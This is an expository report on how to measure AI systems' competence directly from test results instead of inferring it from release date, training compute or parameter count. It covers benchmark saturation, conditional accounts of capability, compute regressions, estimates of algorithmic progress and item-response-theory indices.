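# Measuring the competence of AI systems without relying on release date, compute or model size

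## Competence, performance and the system being tested

An AI system's competence is what it can do under suitable conditions, for example translate a contract or repair a faulty program. Researchers and regulators often judge it by facts that are easier to look up: the system's release date, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it (its training compute), and the number of adjustable values inside it (its parameter count). None of these scale indicators records how the system performs on a task, and two systems with the same date, compute and size can differ in what they can do. To measure competence directly, researchers set tasks, record the answers and infer from them what the system can do. Psychologists have measured people in this way for more than a century, and much of the statistics comes from their work.

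### Training and testing a language model

Most of these systems contain a large language model, a program that computes likely continuations of a given text. Its core is a neural network made of layers of simple numerical units. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called its weight, and the weights make up most of the model's parameters.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the training in stages. Developers first gather and clean a huge body of text. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right fragment more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information but has not been specially trained to follow instructions. In post-training,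 developers train it to do so, using chosen examples and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program confirms are correct, such as a sum or a piece of code. They then connect the model to a chat window, web search, filters and other software. Running the finished model is called inference. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the effort setting controls how much computation may go into those steps.

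A test of such a model is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each task is called an item. An item in an arithmetic benchmark might be 23 + 34, with 57 as the only correct answer. An item in a programming benchmark might consist of a faulty program and checks that the repaired version must pass. The score is often the percentage of items answered correctly.

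A benchmark becomes saturated when the best systems all score so high that it no longer separates them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. Developers may also leave out a benchmark because of its cost or because the result would make their model look bad.

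Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put a number on this. They take the best score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, both as fractions, and compare the gap between them with the error that one would expect in that gap from the limited number of items. For an effective number of items m, the expected error is

√( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ).

The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap divided by this error. The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to the error, and near 0 when the gap is large enough to distinguish the systems clearly. The team sets m to the square root of the actual number of items so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results.

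The choice of m strongly affects the index. Suppose the best system scores 92% and the fifth best 90% on 10,000 items. If m is the square root of the number of items, 100, the expected error is about 4 percentage points and the index is about 0.78, which falls in the band for high saturation. If m is the full 10,000, the error drops to 0.4 points and the index is practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, but that count deserves less trust than their ranking of the benchmarks. When they switched from the square root to the full number of items, the ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five bands.

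A high index is also ambiguous. The top five systems may cluster at a low score, which the team calls stagnation, and the scores of later systems may spread out again. If the top systems cluster at a high score, they may have mastered the task, or the test may have too few hard items to show the remaining differences between them. Either way, a saturated benchmark sets a lower bound on the competence of the top systems but doesn't show how far above it they are.

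### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in the 1960s. Competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance is the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion, when tiredness or limited memory can cause mistakes. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows how to conjugate the verb. Likewise, a listener who loses track of a sentence with three nested clauses knows how clauses nest but has run out of working memory. In AI testing the terms have slightly different meanings: performance is what a system did on a particular test under particular conditions, and competence is what it can do under suitable conditions.

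Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that people who compare humans with machines had neglected the distinction between performance and competence, although psychologists who study infants and animals rely on it heavily. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall. Yet they stare longer, as if surprised, when experimenters show them a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats. They drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee, is the opposite case. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. His failure to do so even when he didn't have to speak is good evidence that he lacked the competence.

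Firestone applied the same reasoning to programs that classify images. Some of these programs had labelled patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" with high confidence. This did not prove that they saw nothing as people do, because they could answer only from a fixed list of labels, which did not include "grey bars on a swirl". When experimenters held people to labels from the same list, people agreed with the program more often than chance would predict. Other failures cannot be explained this way. Nine networks learned to judge whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. People and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and the experimenters had ruled out blurred vision as a cause, so Firestone accepts this as a real difference between people and those networks.

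A language model's performance can fall short of its competence. For example, a base model may fail a test about a story character's false belief because it cannot reply in the required format, even though it assigns a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a case of this kind. Performance can also exceed competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates both possibilities with a student who panics and performs badly despite being competent, and a student who cheats and performs well without being competent. It objects that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost only to discount successes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the related worry that it is easy to excuse human mistakes as performance errors while counting every mistake by a machine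 against its competence.

Both complaints seem fair, but if any failure can count as "mere performance", no result can ever show that a system is unable to do something. The work with infants and with Nim suggests that researchers should name the constraint they blame for a failure, remove it, and test again.

### A conditional account of capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task were it to try. More fully, there must be some set of background conditions (such as a prompt and a way of selecting the output) under which, across a suitable range of items, the output is reliably correct whenever "the model is doing this task" is the best explanation of it. A model counts as trying to add if the hypothesis that it is adding predicts its outputs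 better than rival hypotheses do, such as that it is multiplying or repeating something it has stored. Trying in this sense does not imply that the model has a mind, and a model can try to add and still get the sum wrong.

The word "reliably" excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word fragment at random. It has some tiny chance of printing a correct proof of any theorem, but nobody would credit it with mathematical ability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses the word "capability" less strictly. It defines accuracy as the chance of a correct answer in one attempt, and capability as the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt scores 63% at k = 100 and more than 99.9% at k = 1,000. This measure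 is useful when something else, such as a proof checker, can pick out the right answer, though the success then belongs to the model and the checker together. For dangerous tasks a single success may be worrying enough, and Harding and Sharadin accept that the required reliability varies with the task.

The condition about trying is needed for a harder case. Two systems might each answer 900 of 1,000 arithmetic items correctly, one by adding and the other by repeating answers stored from training data that included these items. Their scores will stay equal however often anyone reruns the benchmark, so reliability on these items cannot distinguish the two systems.

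Harding and Sharadin's test is to alter the items. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 34 should change the answer, but rewording "what is 23 + 34?" as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. The adding system handles both changes correctly. The memorising system may still print 57 after the number changes, or stop giving the right answer when the wording changes. In either case, recall explains its output better than addition does. The evaluator then discards that output and judges the system on the rest.

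If a system has memorised nearly everything, few outputs are left to judge once the memorised ones are discarded. A system that never tries to add satisfies the rule "it succeeds whenever it tries" only because it has no attempts that could fail. Harding and Sharadin recognise this problem and advise evaluators to be less confident the more outputs they have had to discard. The altered items therefore remove the evidence that the second system can add, but they don't prove that it cannot, since a system that has memorised the answers may also be able to add. A set of new items that neither system can have seen would settle the question.

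Researchers have found both kinds of false success in practice. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using three shortcuts, one of which was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell on items that researchers had designed to make the shortcuts fail. GPT-4 had memorised most of a well-known dataset of causes and effects. Memorising is not always a fault, though. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who has memorised which of certain Ming vases are forgeries. He could help an auctioneer who sells only those vases, but no other auctioneer. A claim of competence should therefore state the range of items it covers.

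The account has weak points, most of which its authors acknowledge. In translation, almost any change to the text changes the right answer, so testers have few harmless alterations to try. It is unclear how much an item must be reworded before a model can no longer answer it from memory, and developers rarely publish their training data. A counterexample in principle is a model whose post-training worked so well that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, but "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of it. Harding and Sharadin can respond by requiring that there be some practical way to get the model to try. The case is hypothetical so far, because clever prompts or a little further training can overcome known training of this kind.

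### The system as the object of the test

An evaluator cannot test a set of weights alone. The core of a language model is a function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that might come next. To get an answer from it, an evaluator needs software that cuts text into tokens, a procedure that selects the next token from the scores, and a prompt. Commercial products add hidden instructions, filters, search tools and programs that run the code the model writes. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with an interface and web access.

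A system is the trained model together with its prompt, tools, surrounding software and effort setting, and a test score measures all of these together. Harding and Sharadin instead identify the model with the core function and treat everything else as background conditions, which lets them say that a badly prompted model keeps its capability. They regard this as a convention, and they allow that elaborate surrounding software may amount to a new model. The choice of definition can determine whether an AI counts as able to produce harmful output. If a filter catches all such output, the system with the filter cannot produce it, but the model inside still can. The system's capability is the relevant one when people use the product through the company's website, but the model's becomes relevant when someone has downloaded the weights and can leave the filter off.

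The same issue affects comparisons between models. HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, gives every model an identical prompt because its developers regard prompts as part of how users behave. Harding and Sharadin reply that a single prompt may hamper one model more than another, and that each model should be tested in the conditions in which it does best, provided that the prompt does not give the answer away. They have the better argument for measuring competence, since competence concerns suitable conditions and these differ between models. Identical prompts suit a buyer who wants to know what an untrained user will get. Scores also depend on effort settings and on elicitation, the work of prompting, equipping or further training a model until its performance shows its competence. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the system that was tested.

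### Two senses of "independent"

A measure of competence can be defined independently of release date, compute and model size by calculating it only from test items and the system's answers. It may still correlate strongly with all three, because newer and larger systems tend to do better. That correlation is a finding rather than a defect in the measure, and researchers can establish it only because they measured competence separately from these indicators.

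"Independent" can also describe what remains after subtraction. A meteorologist who takes the average July temperature away from today's reading learns whether today is warm for July. In the same way a researcher can fit a line that predicts a competence score from training compute, and keep the remainder:

remainder = score − (a + b × log compute),

where a and b are the constants of the fitted line. A positive remainder means that the system does better than others with similar compute. Akhtar and colleagues provide a worked case with benchmarks in place of systems. Benchmarks with more citations tended to be more saturated, but they also tended to be older. Once the team had controlled for age, the correlation that remained was 0.22 (p = 0.12), too weak to tell from chance with 60 benchmarks, though not evidence that citations make no difference.

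The two kinds of number measure different things. The most competent system in the world would have a remainder of zero if it did exactly as well as its compute predicts. An investor could use that remainder to judge how efficiently the developer works, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the system can do. Measuring competence without relying on date, compute or size requires only independence by definition. Subtraction is also open to dispute. If a larger model can do more because it is larger, removing the effect of size also removes part of the competence the researcher set out to measure.

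## Release date, training compute and parameter count as stand-ins for competence

A system's release date is the day its developer first makes it available. Researchers count its training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers of closed models seldom publish this figure, but outsiders can estimate it if they know the parameter count and the amount of training text. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use the standard approximation

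compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model takes roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how the weights should change. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

These scale indicators have advantages over benchmarks. Running a benchmark costs money and requires access to the finished model, whereas a release date or parameter count can often be looked up. Developers also set the parameter count and compute budget before training starts, so planners can know both months before there is a model to test.

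Scale indicators are also hard to inflate by training for tests. One modified version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model from Meta, scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark, while the next-best version of the same base model scored 36%. The top scorer's maker had named it "Benchmaxx", after the slang for tuning a model to benchmarks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the case without investigating the cause. Whatever the cause, the compute on record for the base model stayed the same.

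### The argument for using them

The argument for treating a scale indicator as a measure of competence assumes that the indicator rises with competence on average and that this relation is stable. Stability means that the same compute, size or date goes with about the same competence regardless of who built the model, how or when. The average relation is enough for statements about large groups of models, but estimating a particular model's competence from its compute also requires stability.

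The average relation is on firm ground. Mertens and colleagues collected 809 language models from between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They fitted

ln( y / (1 − y) ) = β₀ + β log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder,

where y is the score after a correction for guessing. The estimate of β was 0.79, which means that ten times the compute takes a model from 30% to about 49% if period and developer stay the same. Compute matters most among the top models. The best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5, scored 85%. The estimated growth in compute between them, about 5,000-fold, was by itself more than enough to account for the rise.

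The same regression provides much weaker evidence of stability. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across the 809 models, and 47% remained unexplained even after the team accounted for period and developer.

### Developers, distillation and further training

Mertens and colleagues convert each developer's effect into a compute factor, 10^(effect/β). Microsoft's effect was 1.41, which means a typical small developer would have needed about 60 times as much compute to match its scores. DeepSeek's factor was only 2.3. Models from the same developer also differed widely in efficiency. After the team adjusted for time period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. On hard competition mathematics, the ratio was 186.

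Some of Microsoft's lead may come from how the formula counts compute. Its small Phi models learned largely from synthetic text written by other models, and the formula leaves out the compute that went into those models. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", raises the same problem more sharply. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute. The 3% figure is right for a developer who already has the teacher, but one starting from nothing would have to train both models, which would make the student look slightly inefficient.

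Release date and training compute can rank small, recent models very differently. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro. Early in their data this was Google's Flan-UL2, which was trained with 10^23.1 FLOP and scored 16.6%. Later it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which was trained with 10^21.4 FLOP and scored 18.0%. Minitron ranks well ahead by date but used only about a fiftieth of the compute, and the two models did about equally well. Nvidia made Minitron by pruning and distilling a larger model, so part of the fifty-fold difference is probably compute used on the larger model that Minitron's figure leaves out.

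Post-training, the training that follows pre-training, further weakens the link between training compute and competence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. Ho's essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks by about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because their data don't record the compute these models use while answering. Their results therefore describe an older kind of model than today's leading ones.

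For closed models, even the compute figure is a guess. The team took its figure for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 FLOP, from a website that publishes estimates. The safety report says only that the largest training runs probably exceed 10^26 FLOP. If the website's figure is ten times too high, compute grew 500-fold rather than 5,000-fold. When the team dropped every model whose compute figure came from that website, compute remained the main driver of the top scores. The average relation between compute and scores holds despite this uncertainty, but the figures are too uncertain to rank two closed models.

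Parameter count is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, so its size differs by a factor of 18 depending on which number is used. The active parameter count determines the compute per token, but the total count was the better predictor of competence at one simple task, exact counting.

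### Models of the same year

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested how well 205 models could count identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between. The test started with one item and added one at a time. A model's counting capacity is the longest string for which it gives the exact count more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Parameter counts were public for only 103 of the models. Among these, total parameter count had a correlation of 0.69 with counting capacity, and the number of active parameters added nothing to the prediction.

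Release date was a far worse predictor of counting capacity. Across release-year cohorts, the median capacity rose only 1.6-fold, while the median context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) grew about 80-fold. Individual models' capacities differed by a factor of about a hundred, so most of the variation must be between models released in the same year. Knowing a model's release year therefore helps very little in predicting how far it can count. Among recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96 items, Claude Opus 5 reached 179 and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352.

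A newer model can do worse than its predecessor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted to 320, while Claude Sonnet 5 reached only 92. Repeated tests of one model sometimes differ by 20 to 30%, which is much too little to explain that drop.

Counting is an extreme case. Later models do better on most benchmarks, often by a lot, and Dai and Fan do not claim that useful work requires counting identical letters. But release date can stand in for general competence only if it also predicts abilities that developers have not been trying to improve, and it does not predict how well models count.

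### Compute and the highest attainable score

The studies so far measure how well compute predicts the score of an ordinary model. Zhang and colleagues estimate how high a model can score given its pre-training compute, which is a test more favourable to compute. They used about 5,000 existing test results from a public leaderboard and tested more than 2,000 further checkpoints (saved versions of models) themselves. Many of these share a base model and differ only in post-training.

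For each of six benchmarks, the team estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given compute exceed. This boundary has the form

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz)),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's pre-training compute. The curve starts near y₀, rises with compute and levels off at y₀ + L. In fitting it, the team gave a model above the curve 49 times the weight of a model equally far below, which pushes the curve up until about 2% of the models remain above it. They could have used the record score at each level of compute instead. But records rise simply because more people try, and a single case like "Benchmaxx" can set one.

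Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundary was stable over time by dividing the leaderboard models into four periods. The first covered mid-2024 and earlier, and the last covered the first three months of 2025. They fitted the boundary to the models from one period and checked how many models from the next period fell below it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Boundary in later periods |
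|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% | Some movement early on |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning problems | 70.0% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | Moved upwards |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 56.3% | Stable |

"Stable" means that the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This standard is looser than it sounds, because a boundary with 96% of new models below it still qualifies, even though twice as many exceed it as intended. A flat boundary that ignored compute missed its target by an average of 3.6 points across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 points for the curve. Taking compute into account clearly helps, but the team overstates the relation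 on the four stable tasks by calling it "nearly deterministic".

The leaderboard periods are also short. The newly tested models extend the check to March 2026, and their best scores still fell below the old boundaries on most tasks. The main exceptions were again in mathematics, chiefly among models trained with a lot of compute.

Mathematics probably behaved differently because of post-training. On MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the boundary before post-training, since they acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training. On MATH Level 5 they start far below it, so better post-training methods can raise scores a great deal without any change in pre-training compute. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the team's fitted boundary rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro rise is still large for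 a "stable" task, though part of it may come from developers training models of the same size on more text, which increases compute but not parameter count.

Leaked test questions are another possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested for leakage in AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, by checking whether models released after the contest did better on it than their scores on an older mathematics benchmark would predict. In a sample of 90 models, the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). This test cannot rule out leakage from the older benchmark, because its questions were public before any of the models were released.

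A boundary of this kind is useful to a developer with a fixed budget, but much less useful for judging an existing model, which may fall anywhere below it. The boundary itself does not always rise with compute. Among leading models, many of them closed, the team found that scores on the hardest GPQA questions rose with compute, while scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of AIME showed no such pattern.

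### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Researchers call the fall over time in the compute needed for a fixed competence *algorithmic progress*. The name is slightly misleading, because better training data may account for much of it. They often express it through effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

If new methods make training three times as efficient, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount the old methods would need for the same result.

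Suppose the compute needed to reach a fixed level of competence falls threefold every year. If a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, an equally competent model three years later would take 10²⁵ / 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Measuring competence by compute would therefore score the later model 27 times lower. For the same reason, a legal threshold set in FLOP would have to come down over time, as *The Closing Window* (2026) points out.

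The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). Using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about the same rate from the falling price of using open models, after correcting for cheaper hardware.

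A newer estimate is twice as fast. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models on one capability scale, C, which they fit to scores on many benchmarks. They then assume

C = k ln(compute) + b.

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute under an unchanged training recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The team estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, assuming that models within a generation share a recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Because the exponent is divided by k, small errors in k change the result a lot. The factor is about 4 with k from Llama 2 alone (0.20) and about 20 with k from Llama 3.1 (0.12).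 Twelve models provide little data for such a sensitive estimate, and the team gives a range from 1 to 50.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, argued for much faster rates. He distinguished progress at the frontier from catch-up, which is how quickly others can match an existing level of competence with less compute. Catch-up may be faster because later developers can distil the leading models and already know that the goal is achievable. Scher chose a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold, with individual lines ranging from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

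Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the result was driven by two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought that the wide scatter of the lines showed the method was unreliable, and that later models might owe some of their scores to tuning for benchmarks. This worry seems right. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which would be a 244-million-fold improvement if extrapolated to a year. Even so, Shah himself forecast a 13-fold fall in a year for one level of the index, so he and Scher disagreed more about the method than about the likely rate.

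The original estimate may also have been too high. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill showed that such an estimate can be biased if developers with more data also have systematically better or worse algorithms. The 2024 regression attributes much less benefit to larger datasets than controlled experiments do, and it attributes the difference to algorithms. Whitfill's rough first estimate was that this overstates the logarithm of the rate of progress by a factor of nine, so threefold a year would become 1.13-fold.

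Applied to the example of 10²⁵ FLOP, these rates give very different answers:

| Annual fall in required compute | Source | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13-fold | Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias*, applied to the 2024 rate | 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 1.0 × 10²² FLOP |
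| 16-fold | Scher, median | 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 60-fold | Scher, weighted average, rounded | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The last row is hard to believe as a three-year forecast. That much compute would train a one-billion-parameter model on fewer than eight billion tokens. Scher's overall guess was lower, at 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Anson Ho guesses 10-fold, with an interval from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". A rate of several-fold a year seems the most reasonable estimate, but it is too rough to convert an old compute figure into a new one with any precision.

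Algorithmic efficiency may not improve at a single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM network. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage exceeds 20,000 times. That is a big extrapolation, since the largest experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP. If it is roughly right, though, much of the progress that seemed to come from a series of new methods came from a few old ones whose benefits grew as developers scaled up. The efficiency gain in the formula for effective compute would then depend on the size of the training run, so a conversion that holds for small models would fail for large ones.

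## One scale fitted to many benchmarks

No single benchmark can measure AI progress for long, because the leading systems get close to its maximum score and much weaker ones may score zero. Ho and colleagues point out in the Rosetta Stone paper that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Scores can rise quickly even on benchmarks designed to be difficult for AI. Leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Testers keep moving on to harder benchmarks and seldom run old models on them, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative benchmark in common.

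Index makers combine benchmark scores in two ways. Some average the scores on a fixed list of tests, using weights they choose by hand. Others use the models that took several tests to work out how hard each test is, then place every model and test on one scale.

### Averages with fixed weights

The best-known average is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models. Version 5, released in October 2026, covers nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The index is the sum of a model's test scores, each multiplied by the test's weight, so a score of 60% on a test with a weight of 15% adds 9 points. Anyone can check the calculation and see from the weights what the company considers important.

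The result, however, depends on which tests are on the list. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced three old tests with harder ones. The top score fell from 73 to 50, according to the news site The Decoder, even though the models had not become worse.

Version 5 had a more interesting effect. It widened the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due for release but not yet out, had 46. The scores on individual tests show where the 12 points come from:

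| Test added or replaced in version 5 | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks on a computer) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (a refined Humanity's Last Exam) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | 46% | at most 28% | at least 2.7 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research-level physics) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

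These four tests make up half of the index and account for at least 11 of the 12 points. The two models score about the same on the other half, most of which Artificial Analysis carried over from the previous version. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best score of any model on one test in that half, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

So the choice of tests explains most of the wider gap. Version 5 may stretch all differences, or open models may be especially weak on its new tests. Comparing effort settings of the same model gives a rough estimate of the stretching. When the index changed, the difference between the lowest and highest settings doubled from 10 points to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol and grew from 20 to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If version 5 stretches all differences by a factor of 1.5 to 2, a gap of 3 points should have become one of 4 to 6. The rest of the increase would then reflect a particular weakness of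 Kimi K3.1 Pro on the new tests. The estimate is only rough because extra effort may also raise scores more on the new tests than it did on the old ones.

Some of the stretching is arithmetic, because removing questions that every model solves widens the gaps between scores. The full CritPt v2 has 70 questions, and Artificial Analysis dropped 30 that seven leading models had solved in every attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 16 percentage points on the remaining 40. If both models also solve all 30 dropped questions, the same answers give a lead of only 9 points on the full set.

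Developers of open models may also have tuned them to public benchmarks, in which case the old gap of 3 points understated the real difference. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that open-weight models are tuned more aggressively to such benchmarks. This tuning helps less on tests with private questions, which now make up 60% of the Intelligence Index. But Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which contribute more than half of the gap, aren't private. Private questions therefore can't be the main reason the gap changed, although developers had also had less time to tune their models to the newest tests.

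The size of the gap also depends on what counts as open. Among models that people could already download in October, the best two scored 32, which put them 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

A weighted average is also expensive to use for comparisons over time, because each new version requires someone to run all the old models again. Until November 2026, the website Globaia used the Intelligence Index for its chart of the AI race since 2023. It then switched to a fitted index because version 5 covered only the newest models. Artificial Analysis had evidently seen the same problem, since it launched a separate Progress Index together with version 5. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes this index as an item response theory estimate across the company's tests. The company now uses the Progress Index for its charts over time, including the one that compares open and closed models, and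 keeps the Intelligence Index for ranking current models.

### How item response theory links different tests

Psychometricians developed item response theory to compare students who had sat different exams. A mark of 70% on a hard exam may show more ability than 85% on an easy one, so the theory estimates the difficulty of the exam and the ability of the student together. The version that AI researchers use for whole benchmarks is

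score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the expected score is σ(0), or 50%, and it rises as C increases. The slope α determines how sharply the expected score rises around C = D.

C, D and α cannot be observed directly, so researchers estimate them from the scores alone, by finding the values that best reproduce a table that usually has many gaps. For example, suppose there are two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, each with a slope of 1. Model X was tested only on Easy and scored 50%. Model Z was tested only on Hard and scored 73%. Model Y was tested on both and scored 88% on Easy and 27% on Hard.

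Turning the formula round gives

C − D = ln( score / (1 − score) ) / α.

If Easy has a difficulty of 0, Model X's capability is also 0, because it scored 50% on Easy. Model Y scored 88% on Easy, and ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, so its capability is about 2. Its 27% on Hard corresponds to about −1, so Hard is about 1 unit above Model Y, at 3. Model Z scored 73% on Hard, which corresponds to about +1, so its capability is about 4.

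Models X and Z are now on the same scale, although they never took the same test. The fit also predicts the missing scores, about 98% for Model Z on Easy and about 5% for Model X on Hard. Averaging each model's available scores instead would have put Model Y at 57.5%, barely above Model X, because Model Y took the hard test and Model X didn't.

Model Y is the only link between Easy and Hard in this example. Without it, one could raise Hard and Model Z together by any amount and still match every score. An error in Model Y's results also affects the estimates for other models. Suppose Model Y had memorised some answers to Easy and would otherwise have scored 73%. Its true capability would then be 1, which would put Hard at 2 and Model Z at 3. The inflated score would therefore have raised Model Z's estimate by a full unit, even though Model Z never took Easy. In a real index, many models link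 each pair of benchmarks, so such errors partly cancel unless they all go in the same direction.

Four scores were just enough here because the slopes were known. If the slopes also had to be estimated from the data, there would be one more unknown than four scores can determine. Real indexes therefore need far more overlap than this example has.

### Zero points, units and Elo ratings

Setting Easy at 0 was arbitrary. The formula depends on C and D only through their difference, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. The unit is arbitrary too, because dividing all capabilities and difficulties by 10 and multiplying all slopes by 10 also leaves the predictions unchanged. Temperature scales likewise have an arbitrary zero and unit, which Celsius fixed by setting the freezing point of water at 0 and the boiling point at 100.

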